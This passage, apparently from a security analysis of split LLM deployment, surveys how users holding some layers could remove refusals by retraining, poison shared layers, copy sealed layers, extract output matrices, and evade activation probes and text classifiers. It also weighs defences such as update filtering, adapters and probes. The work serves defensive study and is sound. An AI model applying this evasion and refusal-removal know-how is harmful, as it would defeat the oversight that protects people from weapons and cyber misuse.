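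The best-known early attack is feature-space hijacking, from 2021. In the basic form of split learning, the client runs the first layers and adjusts them using gradients from the server. A hijacking server instead sends gradients that train the client's layers to imitate a network the server built and can decode, so the client sends its private data in a form the server can read. Liu and colleagues point out that the server has stopped training the real task, which a client can notice by feeding in mislabelled examples and watching the gradients. In a later attack, SplitSpy, the server detects the mislabelled examples and returns gradients from the real task for those.

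Reversing the roles changes what each attack is worth.

| Attack | Usual attacker, and what they exploit | With an untrusted user as the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-space hijacking | Server; the client applies any gradients it receives | Carries over if the provider applies users' gradients |
| Reconstructing inputs | Server; the client's hidden states reveal its data | Little to gain, since the user wrote the prompt |
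| Label inference | Server; the client's gradients depend on the labels | Nothing to gain, since the user chose the labels |
| Copying the other party's layers | Server; the client holds only a few layers | Carries over, but the user has many more layers to copy |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Client; the server trains on whatever the client sends | Applies directly |

*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two ways for a server to plant a trigger-activated backdoor and found split learning highly resistant to both. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of these attacks, attributes this resistance to the server having no direct access to the training data. Later attackers got around this by building stand-ins for the client's layers.

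The limitation behind the early failures doesn't apply to the user in a head-body-tail split, who holds both the text and the right answers. Liu and colleagues note that a client in that position can readily use ordinary backdoor techniques, so the early failures should not reassure a provider.

### Training through the cut

A provider that lets users train its layers gives them a way to alter the part of the model they can't touch directly. Suppose the provider's layers have weights $\phi$ and turn input $x_i$ into the hidden state $h_i$. The user sends back a vector $v_i$ for each hidden state, which is meant to be the gradient of the user's error, and the provider makes the update

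$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \lambda \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\top} v_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. The provider computes the derivative in brackets itself, but $v_i$ comes entirely from the user. In a head-body-tail split, the provider sees neither the user's final layers nor the target answers, so it has no error of its own to compare with $v_i$. The user can push the hidden states in any direction they like, one small step at a time.

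A user who trains on harmful examples doesn't have to forge anything. If the user sends the true gradients, the whole model learns from those examples, as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. The provider then loses the protection that frozen lower layers gave in Lee and colleagues' tests when the data contained only a few harmful examples.

Attacks can also weaken the provider's monitoring. When Lee and colleagues attacked all the layers, their probe's scores drifted so far that its original threshold was often useless. A user who can train the lower layers could cause the same drift, perhaps unintentionally.

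If all users train the same lower layers, one user's updates also change the model for everyone else. How quickly this happens depends on how the provider combines the updates. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which Gajbhiye and colleagues compared two systems where malicious clients flipped their training labels. Both systems were vulnerable, but the one that averaged all clients' updates was much more resistant than the one that updated the server's layers after each client in turn.

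### Filtering out bad updates

Defences against malicious clients mostly look for updates that differ from the rest. In *SecureSplit*, Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026) transform the hidden states that clients send so that poisoned ones lie farther from the others, find the median, and discard any that are too far from it. They tested this method on image classifiers in which the clients hold the lower layers and the server holds the labels. Without a defence, backdoor attacks succeeded 72–94% of the time. They report that the method also withstood an attack designed against it.

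The method relies on most of the training data being clean. Dou and colleagues argue that an attacker who poisoned most of it would be easy to catch. That is reasonable when many clients train one classifier together, but a user who wants a model that answers harmful requests can make all of their own examples harmful. The filter would then have to compare that user's data with other users' data, which may differ for legitimate reasons.

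*SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the arrangement considered here because it defends a server whose clients take turns training. After each turn, the server checks how the frequency pattern of its own layers' weights has changed and how far the weights have rotated, which requires no cooperation from the client. If the change looks malicious, the server restores the last version it classified as benign. Dou and colleagues report better results than SafeSplit after adapting their method to the same setting, but both teams were looking for backdoors. It is unknown whether either method would detect a gradual loss of refusal.

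*Pigeon-SL* (Park, Quek and Seo, 2025) describes a defense that doesn't require identifying the attacker. To tolerate up to $N$ malicious clients, it divides all the clients into $N+1$ groups, so at least one group is entirely honest, and trains a separate copy of the model with each group. The server keeps the copy with the lowest error on a shared test set and starts the next round from it.

This method is clever, but it takes a lot of computation if anyone can open an account, because tolerating 50 malicious users means training 51 copies in every round. The selection rule also measures the wrong thing for a safety policy, since a model that has stopped refusing may still predict ordinary text just as well. The provider would have to add refusal tests and use its own copy of the upper layers to produce the answers.

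Shabbir and colleagues conclude that split learning lacks robust ways to verify the integrity of training. *ZORRO* (2025) proposes having clients prove cryptographically that they ran a defence on their own machines. A much simpler response is never to apply users' gradients to shared layers. Then $\phi$ stays fixed, and users can change the lower layers only by replacing them.

### Replacing the provider's layers

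A user with a good enough copy of the lower layers would no longer need the provider, so the provider could not filter their prompts or stop them by closing their account. The best evidence on whether a user could make such a copy comes from the sealed-layers experiment mentioned in the first section. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment and the system, called SOLID.

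In this threat model, a thief on the customer's premises can read the weights of the open layers but not the sealed ones. The thief knows the architecture of both parts, can query the model freely, and sees its final answers and the vectors the sealed part outputs. A user who holds the final layers of a split model has nearly the same access.

The thief's replacement layers have the right shape but start from random weights. Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the attack:

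- training the whole model, including the open layers, on the original's answers
- training only the replacement layers on those answers
- training the replacement layers to reproduce the vectors from the sealed part

They measure success with the *distillation ratio*. For a set $I$ of sealed layers and attack data $D$, this is

$$R(I) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[s(f(X;\theta_{\text{dist}}(I,D)),\,Y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[s(f(X;\theta),\,Y)\big]},$$

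where $s$ scores an answer to question $X$ against the right answer $Y$, $\theta$ are the original weights and $\theta_{\text{dist}}$ are the thief's. A ratio of 100% means the copy does as well as the original. Huang and colleagues average it over sixteen benchmarks.

The whole-model attack produced the Llama2-70B figures in the first section, about 22% with the bottom layers sealed and 78% with only the last layer sealed. The other two attacks gave results within a percentage point of these. So the vectors from the sealed part, which a user of a split model receives, didn't help this attacker.

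The comparison isn't quite even, because SOLID sealed two of the 80 layers (2.5%, although the text gives 1.25% in one place), against only one at the top. But the gap was nearly as large when Huang and colleagues compared sealing the bottom two layers (21.7%) with sealing the top two (74.9%).

Extra queries barely helped attackers when the bottom layer of Llama2-7B was sealed. When only the last layer was sealed, increasing the number of examples from 51,000 to 500,000 raised the ratio from 86.5% to 96.9%.

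### What a ratio of 22% means

The copy keeps a fifth of the original's performance but isn't useful, as the scores for Llama2-70B, in percent, show.

| Test | Original | Copy, bottom two layers sealed | Copy, top two layers sealed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (two choices) | 80.7 | 50.5 | 79.1 | 50 |
| ARC-easy (four choices) | 80.4 | 25.6 | 76.3 | 25 |
| MMLU (four choices) | 63.1 | 23.2 | 63.6 | 25 |
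| TriviaQA (open questions) | 73.5 | 0.0 | 52.7 | 0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 0 |

The average covers 17 scores, because one benchmark counts twice. Eight come from multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests. A program that guessed at random on those eight and scored zero on the other nine would have a distillation ratio of about 23%, slightly better than the copy. So the thief's model can't answer questions at all, and the result is stronger than the headline figure suggests.

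The ratio is also less informative once a copy is reduced to guessing, because sealing the whole model gives the same result. It can't show how much farther from success the thief would be if the vendor sealed more layers. That matters for a split model because the provider holds most of the network. On Llama2-7B, sealing one layer, the first ten or the first sixteen all gave ratios close to that of sealing all 32. A provider holding 28 of the 32 layers is surely no worse off than one holding fewer, but the experiment can't measure how much better off it is.

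### Where the difficulty lies

Huang and colleagues also sealed one layer of Llama2-7B at a time. Each ratio below is one average score divided by another, rather than an average of the ratios for each benchmark. This method puts the floor at about 31%.

| Sealed layer | Copy's average score as a share of the original's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 7 | 32% |
| 16 | 37% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 24 | 69% |
| 28 | 80% |
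| 30 | 86% |
| All | 31% |

Replacing a layer thus gets easier from about the middle of the network upwards. In Mistral-7B the change comes later, around layer 24. In Phi-2, a smaller model, only the first pair of layers was hard to replace, and the copy reached 56% when the next pair was sealed instead. In the tiny OPT-350M, the copy reached at least 81% wherever a couple of layers were sealed. A provider shouldn't assume a layer is hard to copy before testing it, though a cut near the top keeps all the difficult layers on the provider's side.

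In the head-body-tail split, the user also has the first layers. One system that Huang and colleagues used for comparison left the first six layers open and sealed the rest. The copy again ended at the floor, with 21.8% on Llama2-70B. That system also added noise to the model's outputs, so it doesn't exactly match the head-body-tail split.

They offer a theorem to explain the pattern. It models a layer as

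$$\varphi(X) = X + \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XQ\,(XK)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_Q}\,\lVert X\rVert^2}\right) X ,$$

where each row of $X$ is one token's vector, $Q$ and $K$ are weight matrices of bounded size, and $d_Q$ is their width. There are infinitely many layers, and the thief has replaced exactly one of them, a fraction $\alpha$ of the way up. The theorem gives a threshold $\alpha^*$. If the replaced layer lies below it, the copy's output almost surely collapses, so that every token ends up with the same vector up to scale. Above it, there are models for which some inputs avoid the collapse whatever the thief puts in.

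The proof divides the hidden states into a part that all tokens share and the differences between tokens. Each layer doubles the shared part but multiplies the differences by at most $1+\beta$, where $\beta$ is below 1 and depends on the bound on the weights. Over $L$ layers the differences grow by at most $(1+\beta)^L$. The proof counts on the doubling only in the layers above the replaced one, which gives about $2^{(1-\alpha)L}$. The shared part wins if $1+\beta < 2^{1-\alpha}$, and therefore

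$$\alpha^* = \log_2 \frac{2}{1+\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the threshold is about 0.42, which would be layer 13 of 32.

The theorem's assumptions are very different from the conditions in a real transformer. Its layers have no feed-forward part, and real thieves face finite networks with more than one missing layer. More seriously, the same calculation applies to the original model. Even when no layer is replaced, the shared part doubles at every layer while the differences grow more slowly, so the original's output would also collapse on almost any input. The theorem therefore can't explain why the copy fails while the original works, and the case for hiding the bottom layers depends on the experiments.

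To decide how many layers to seal, SOLID fills the candidate layers with random weights and measures the model's prediction error before any training. It seals the fewest bottom layers for which this error comes within 5% of the error for a fully random model. On the four models from Phi-1.5 to Llama2-7B, this shortcut predicted the outcome of the full attack well, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.98 on average scores. It failed on OPT-350M. Huang and colleagues justify the shortcut by arguing that fine-tuning barely moves the weights of a large network, but this depends on the thief not training for long.

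### Recovering the last layer of commercial models

The final layer of commercial models has also proved easy to copy. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrix of some of OpenAI's production models for less than $20, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security research on hosted models. They estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's matrix would cost less than $2,000. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (2025) notes that an earlier method for extracting a final layer worked only if the rest of the model was public.

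The attack exploits the shape of the last step. The scores for the next token are $P = h_Q E_2$. In a model like Mistral 7B, $h_Q$ has 4,096 numbers and $P$ has about 32,000, so every possible list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 rows of $E_2$. Anyone who collects enough lists will find only 4,096 independent directions among them. That number reveals the model's width, and the directions determine $E_2$ up to an invertible matrix $A$, because

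$$(h_Q A^{-1})(A E_2) = h_Q E_2 .$$

Finlayson and colleagues used the same property in 2024 to infer the width of models behind commercial interfaces and to tell when a provider had updated a model.

A provider that returns scores can respond to attacks by returning fewer scores or by altering them. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes small changes to the scores, generated from a secret hash of the hidden state. The same hidden state should always get the same change, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging the results.

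The provider can use neither response when the user computes the scores, and a user who holds the final layers already has the output matrix. The attack matters more for the lightest split, in which the provider computes everything except the sampling, as in LatticeGen. A full list of scores contains the final hidden state in different coordinates, so keeping the output matrix secret withholds very little.

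A user can't repeat this method to recover the provider's layers one by one, because it depends on a linear step from a narrow vector to a much wider one. A transformer layer is nonlinear, and its output is only as wide as its input.

### A thief with a better starting point

The weakest part of the SOLID experiment is that the attacker started from random weights. The attacker had to relearn everything the sealed layers do from 51,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each, or about 26 million tokens at most. Even the largest attack set held at most 256 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, so the attack's failure isn't very surprising.

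A user trying to steal the provider's lower layers would sensibly start with a public model. If the provider's model is a fine-tuned version of one, its lower layers may differ so little from the public ones that the user could use those instead. Liu and colleagues describe an attack by Chen and colleagues that applies the same idea from the provider's side. It assumes that fine-tuning leaves a model close to its public starting point, and a snooping server uses the public version of the final layers as a stand-in for the client's. The assumption doesn't depend on which party is attacking, so a user could make it too.

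The user should be able to work out quickly which public model to use by comparing their own layers with published weights. *From Models to Services* describes a tool, LLMmap, that doesn't need any weights and distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges.

A provider whose model is secret is much safer. A thief could still train an open model to imitate it, but this is also possible through an ordinary commercial interface, and most of the copy's ability would come from the open model. The split also gives the thief hidden states and a full list of scores for every token to learn from. Nobody seems to have measured how much this extra information helps someone who starts from a capable model instead of random weights.

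Content filters wouldn't stop such a thief. Huang and colleagues built their attack data from exam questions and everyday instructions, which contain nothing a filter would flag. A provider would have to limit the number of queries or look for unusual patterns in them.

### Frozen layers or separate adapters

If copying the lower layers is impractical, users have to stay connected, but they can still change the layers they hold. Huang and colleagues treat this freedom as a benefit. With the bottom two layers of Llama2-70B sealed, fine-tuning raised the mathematics score from 53.2% to 62.4%, compared with 64.1% when every layer was open. The programming score rose from 24.9% to 44.0%, compared with 44.6% when every layer was open.

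In one of the six tasks, alignment, customers trained the model on people's preferences between answers. After training, a sealed model scored 7.46 on a ten-point scale of answer quality, compared with 7.42 for a fully open one. Customers can presumably damage a sealed model's alignment as freely as they can improve it, though Huang and colleagues didn't test that. They did test jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 26.5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version, and they acknowledge that SOLID does little against such attacks.

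Moving the split to a later layer removes much of this freedom, but unevenly. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on mathematics with different numbers of its 32 layers sealed and frozen.

| Sealed layers | GSM8K score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| 0 | 29.0% |
| 0 to 4 | 21.8% |
| 0 to 16 | 20.1% |
| 0 to 24 | 21.4% |
| 0 to 28 | 18.7% |
| All (no fine-tuning possible) | 20.3% |

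With five or more layers frozen, training the model on one difficult skill achieved almost nothing. Lee and colleagues needed only the last four layers of a similar model to remove nearly all its refusals. A provider that freezes all but the last few layers may therefore prevent honest customers from teaching the model a difficult skill while still letting dishonest ones remove its refusals. The effect of freezing may depend on the skill, though, since Lee and colleagues found that a model with 18 frozen layers learned a different task nearly as well as an unrestricted one.

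Separate adapters would serve honest customers better. The provider keeps the shared weights $\phi$ fixed and stores a small set of changes $\Delta_u$ for each user $u$. The lower layers run with weights $\phi + \Delta_u$ for that user, and with different changes or none for everyone else. One user's training then can't affect another user's model, so the provider doesn't need elaborate filtering of shared updates.

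But the adapter does not protect the user's own copy from the user. It lets harmful training reach the lower layers again, with all the effects described above, including probe drift. The provider would have to recalibrate its probes for every adapter, or run them on a second pass through the unmodified layers.

In return, the adapter sits on the provider's machines, where the provider can inspect it. The provider can test it for refusal before using it, delete it, or try the weight repair that Lee and colleagues tested, though an attacker can prepare for this repair.

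An attacker would have little reason to leave such evidence, since they can train the final layers privately without asking for an adapter. Adapters are a reasonable service for customers who need them, and the provider could restrict them to customers it has vetted. For everyone else, the safer default is to keep the lower layers frozen and return no gradients.

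## What the provider can detect from its own layers

A user can retrain the final layers without the provider noticing, but every request to the altered model must still pass through the provider's layers. The provider can check the text it receives and the hidden states it computes for harm, and stop serving the user if it finds any. It cannot see what the user's layers compute from those hidden states.

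### What the provider sees, and when

When the user holds only the last layers, the provider can filter the prompt before sending any hidden states, but it can check each token of the answer only after the user has generated it. If a filter recognises dangerous instructions at the 200th token, the user already has those 200 tokens and the provider can only withhold the rest. Early detection is much more valuable because it leaves the user with less of the answer. A one-token answer, such as "yes", is complete before the provider has seen any of it.

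The user can report different tokens from the ones they keep, but the provider's layers compute the next hidden state from the reported tokens, so the model continues the reported text. To get help with a long harmful answer, the user therefore has to report the answer in some form the provider's layers can follow. They could disguise it, but the model would then be less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two jailbreaks that scatter the request through a longer text and disguise the answer, and found that accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less, and a user who can train the upper layers might find such a disguise more easily.

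### How an activation probe works

An activation probe looks for harm in numbers the model has already computed. It works in four steps.

1. *Features.* The probe takes the hidden state $h_t$ of each token at one layer, or joins the hidden states from several layers into one long vector.
2. *Score.* A linear probe computes $z_t = w^\top h_t + b$, where a higher score means more likely harm. Training on labelled examples sets $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. Some probes use a small neural network instead.
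3. *Aggregation.* The probe combines the scores of many tokens into one.
4. *Threshold.* If the combined score is above a chosen value, the system raises an alert.

The aggregation step matters more than one might expect. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 in a row score 5 and the rest score −1. The mean is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An alternative is a moving average,

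$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1},$$

with the highest $m_t$ as the final score. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it rises above 4 after three of the harmful tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a probe using the mean did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. With the moving average, its performance fell between those of classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much to run as the main model.

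Training labels usually apply to a whole exchange, although a harmful exchange may start harmlessly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* handles this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weighting each token's training error by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens that already score high dominate the sum. The probe therefore pays almost no penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

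The threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Developers usually run the probe on harmless conversations and choose the threshold that flags an acceptable share of them.

Probes take very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the 32-layer example, a probe on the provider's 28 layers would take about 229,000 operations per token.

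### Probes on large models

Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* screens exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange as the model responds. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the text, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

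Anthropic ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% for refusal. Red-teamers, who try to break a system to test it, then spent about 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, and none that worked on all eight.

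A provider could run this system in a split model where the user holds only the last layers, because its classifier takes the prompt and the answer as text. The user could mislead the classifier by reporting a false answer, but the prompt would still be genuine.

Google DeepMind's probes monitor Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. They read only the prompt, which suits a split system because the provider can finish checking it before sending the user anything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads one layer from the middle of the model, takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The paper compares this probe with a simpler one that averages over the whole prompt and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge the text.

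| Type of prompt | Selected probe | Whole-prompt average | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
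| Attacks built up over several messages | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has put probes based on this work into its public Gemini services. But every method did poorly in the last row, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much against attackers who adapt.

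The newest of these probes covers both requests and answers. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built it for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, and describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on long sessions in which an AI agent uses software tools. A language model divided each session into distinct requests, actions and explanations, and labelled over a million of these chunks as harmful or harmless.

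Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On separate test sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. At a stricter 1% limit, the probe detected 65.0% and Kimi K3 detected 27.7%. They were almost equal on whole sessions, where the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. A provider could therefore use either to decide whether to close an account, but the probe is much better at identifying when to stop sending hidden states.

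The number of false alerts depends on the traffic. The probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions, which included many difficult cases, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 sessions the probe would catch about 94 of the 100 harmful ones. It would also flag about 560 harmless ones at the lower rate, or 5,400 at the higher. Most alerts would be false either way, so the provider would need another check before punishing anyone.

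With 64 users at once, the probe reduced Beam's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra graphics card and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model. The test system released each token only after the probe had scored it. A split system could likewise score each hidden state before sending it.

The timing of the alerts matters especially in a split system. In 66% of 2,828 harmful test sessions, the first alert came before or during the first harmful chunk. It came later in 28% and never came in 6%. Alfano and colleagues also replayed 1,282 recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during it. Some of the alerts before the answer may have come while Beam was reasoning, and a user who runs the final layers would already have read that reasoning.

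A user's altered layers may also produce text that the original model would never have written. The probe seems to work even on text from a model it wasn't trained on. A probe trained only on Beam's sessions scored 0.926 on sessions written by another model, DeepSeek V4.1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on DeepSeek's own sessions scored 0.919. Both probes read Beam's hidden states as Beam processed the text, much as a provider's layers process whatever tokens the user reports.

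### How much accuracy is left below the cut

These systems read different parts of the model. The Gemini probe uses one middle layer, which a provider would still have if the model were split near the top. The Beam probe reads the input to block 26, counting from zero, so a provider would have to keep at least the first 26 layers to run it. Alfano and colleagues tried only two other depths, 23 and 30.

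The Anthropic probe reads every layer, including those a split would give to the user. In a test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, it missed around 1.4% of attacks, and every version that used fewer layers did worse. A provider that gave users the top four of 32 layers would probably lose some accuracy, but it would still have most of the vectors the probe combines.

Studies that compare individual layers suggest the loss would be small. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) places its probes about two thirds of the way up three open models, where a linear probe separates malicious from harmless prompts most easily. In a 32-layer model, that is around layer 21, well below the example cut. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes worked consistently well up to the final layer.

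An early cut would make harmful prompts much harder to detect. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, but a probe at layer 8 reached only 0.643. The layer 8 probe separated two harmless collections of text better (0.866), so it mostly detected topics. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports a smaller difference, with accuracy rising from 76% in shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) offers the explanation that the wording of a request registers early in the network, while the intention behind it becomes clear only in later layers. Its detector tracks how the harm score changes from layer to layer, so scores from the early layers alone might still be informative.

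Some probes do depend on the model's final layers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks for a probe that reads only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score. A provider would have to run its own copy of the final layers to use this probe.

Running such a copy could still be worthwhile. The earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large model to classify prompts as harmful or not. This did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much computation as the main model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. In the 32-layer example, a four-layer copy retrained this way would add about a seventh to the provider's computation, and the user could not affect it by changing their own four layers.

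The provider could also leave its copy of the model unmodified and use refusal as a detector. If the original model would refuse a prompt, the provider doesn't send the hidden states. Removing refusal from the user's layers would then not help with that prompt, and the user would need a jailbreak, like any other customer. Nobody appears to have tested this in a split system.

### Attackers who know about the probe

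Results on ordinary harmful prompts can overstate how well a probe works against an attacker. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the layer 16 probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an attacker had adapted to get past the defences. False positives also rose on new data. A threshold set to block 1% of harmless instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a different benchmark. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues more broadly that probes for malicious prompts fail to generalise.

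The Beam results don't settle this, because the recorded attacker had no feedback from the probe. Even without that feedback, 16 of the 88 harmful tasks had at least one successful attack that the probe missed, down from 77 without monitoring. The Anthropic result is stronger evidence because the red-teamers attacked the working system, but that system also had a classifier that read the text.

Splitting the model gives an attacker some extra information, because users receive the hidden states at the cut and can study the same vectors that a probe on that layer would read. The provider could instead probe layer 21, whose vectors users never see, and would lose little accuracy by doing so.

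Monitoring also makes it harder to retrain the upper layers, because the provider sees the text of every training example it processes. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, 25 harmful examples were enough to overcome the protection from freezing the lower layers. If a probe caught 93.1% of such examples, a user would have to send about 360 to get 25 past it, and the probe would flag more than 330.

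That calculation is too favourable to the provider, because misses aren't independent. A user who finds one disguise that works can apply it to every example. Disguise doesn't always work, though. Kramár and colleagues cite evidence that probes catch ciphered attacks better than language models do. The 93.1% figure also comes from cyberattack sessions, not from training data meant to remove a model's refusals.

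If the provider's lower layers are close to a public model's, the user can also train the final layers locally on hidden states from that public model. The provider would then have no chance to notice until the user sends a harmful request to the finished model.

### When the provider receives no text

In the head-body-tail split, text filters work only if the provider can recover the words from the hidden states it receives. Different prompts almost always give different hidden states, but how much the provider recovers in practice depends on what it knows about the user's first layers.

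Cunningham, who built the Mistral 7B prototype, trained a small network on about 880 examples to infer each token from its hidden state alone. This is not the Cunningham of *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

| First layers the user runs | Right on the first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 44.8% | 56.6% |
| 8 | 34.8% | 46.2% |

The test had only 221 tokens and results varied by about 10% between runs, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Always guessing common tokens would be right 3 to 5% of the time. Cunningham regards the figures as a lower bound, because the network did not use the surrounding words and was trained on little data.

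This method needs hidden states for text the provider already knows, but not the weights of the user's layers. A provider that supplied the first layers can produce as many of these hidden states as it likes with its own copy, though they become less reliable once the user changes the layers.

A provider that knows the user's weights can do far better. Fan and Wang's method, ActInv, searches for input vectors that would produce the hidden states the provider received:

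$$\hat h_0 = \arg\min_{h} \; \text{dist}\big(F_C(h),\, h_{\text{sent}}\big).$$

Here $F_C$ is the user's first layers and $h_{\text{sent}}$ is what the user sent. ActInv then replaces each vector it finds with the token whose embedding is nearest. With five layers on the user's side, it recovered more than 98% of the prompt's tokens on most of the ten models tested, which had up to 30 billion parameters.

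Running more layers on the user's side reduces token recovery only somewhat. Fan and Wang tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model and set half of the numbers in each hidden state to zero as a defence. ActInv still recovered 98.9% of the tokens when the user ran two layers and 69.8% when the user ran seven.

Speed is a bigger obstacle to using ActInv for enforcement. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it took an average of 7.2 minutes per prompt on one graphics card, for prompts of about 36 tokens. A faster method that trains a network in advance took 13 seconds but was only 43% accurate, compared with more than 99% for ActInv. A provider couldn't delay every conversation by seven minutes, but it could run ActInv on prompts that a probe had already flagged.

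### Privacy against enforcement

Fan and Wang and Cunningham present text recovery as an attack on the user's privacy. A provider enforcing a safety policy can use the same attack to restore its filters. It can't recover only the harmful prompts, because it has to recover a prompt before a text filter can check it. A provider that requires unmodified first layers can therefore read nearly everything its users write, which leaves them with almost no more privacy than if they sent plain text.

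Users who want real privacy will therefore try to prevent recovery, for instance by fine-tuning their first layers. Cunningham suspects that small random changes wouldn't stop a provider that retrains its decoder. Ordinary noise is a poor defence, because on one of Fan and Wang's smallest models, the amount needed to hide the text also ruined the answers. Fan and Wang propose a better method, PriPert, which calculates changes that spoil recovery but barely affect the model's output. In their example with PriPert at its highest strength, the recovered prompt was gibberish, but the model still answered the question sensibly.

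All of these defences work just as well for someone hiding a harmful request. The provider cannot tell from the hidden states alone whether a user has changed their layers to protect medical records or to get help with an attack.

Activation probes are a partial solution because they don't need text. A provider holding the middle layers could run a probe on each hidden state and learn only a harm score. This would reveal much less than recovering the prompt, but the user would have to trust the provider not to run other probes, such as ones for illness or political opinions.

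The provider would also lose the text check that makes probes practical. In Anthropic's trial, the probe marked 5.5% of traffic as suspicious, and a classifier that checked the text cut this to 0.05%. Without text, the provider would have to act on about 110 times as many alerts or raise the threshold and miss more attacks. It could ask a flagged customer to disclose the conversation, but it could not easily confirm that this was the text it had processed.

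The user also has more ways to evade a probe in this arrangement, because they can send the middle layers any vectors, not only those that correspond to words. The vectors must still carry the request in a form the provider's layers can use, which limits the user's options, but published evaluations of probes mostly test text attacks. Until someone tests probes against users who can choose the vectors, a provider with a strict policy would be safer letting users run only the last layers and receiving prompts as text.

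## Checking or sealing the user's computation

Since a provider can't see what the user's layers compute, it could require users to show that they ran the official final layers. It could rerun some of the user's work and compare the results, demand a cryptographic proof, or put the layers in hardware that the user can't open. Most research on these methods addresses the opposite problem, where a customer checks the company that serves the model.

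### Rerunning the official layers

If the user has only the last layers, the provider can run its own copy of them on the hidden states it sent and check whether it would have picked the tokens the user reported.

Honest runs of the same computation can produce different outputs. Programs usually draw tokens at random, and because computers round their sums, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the scores slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different outputs, even though the program always took the top-scoring token.

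Their method, Token-DiFR, deals with the random draws through a shared seed, a number from which both parties generate the same noise. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary gets the value

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i,$$

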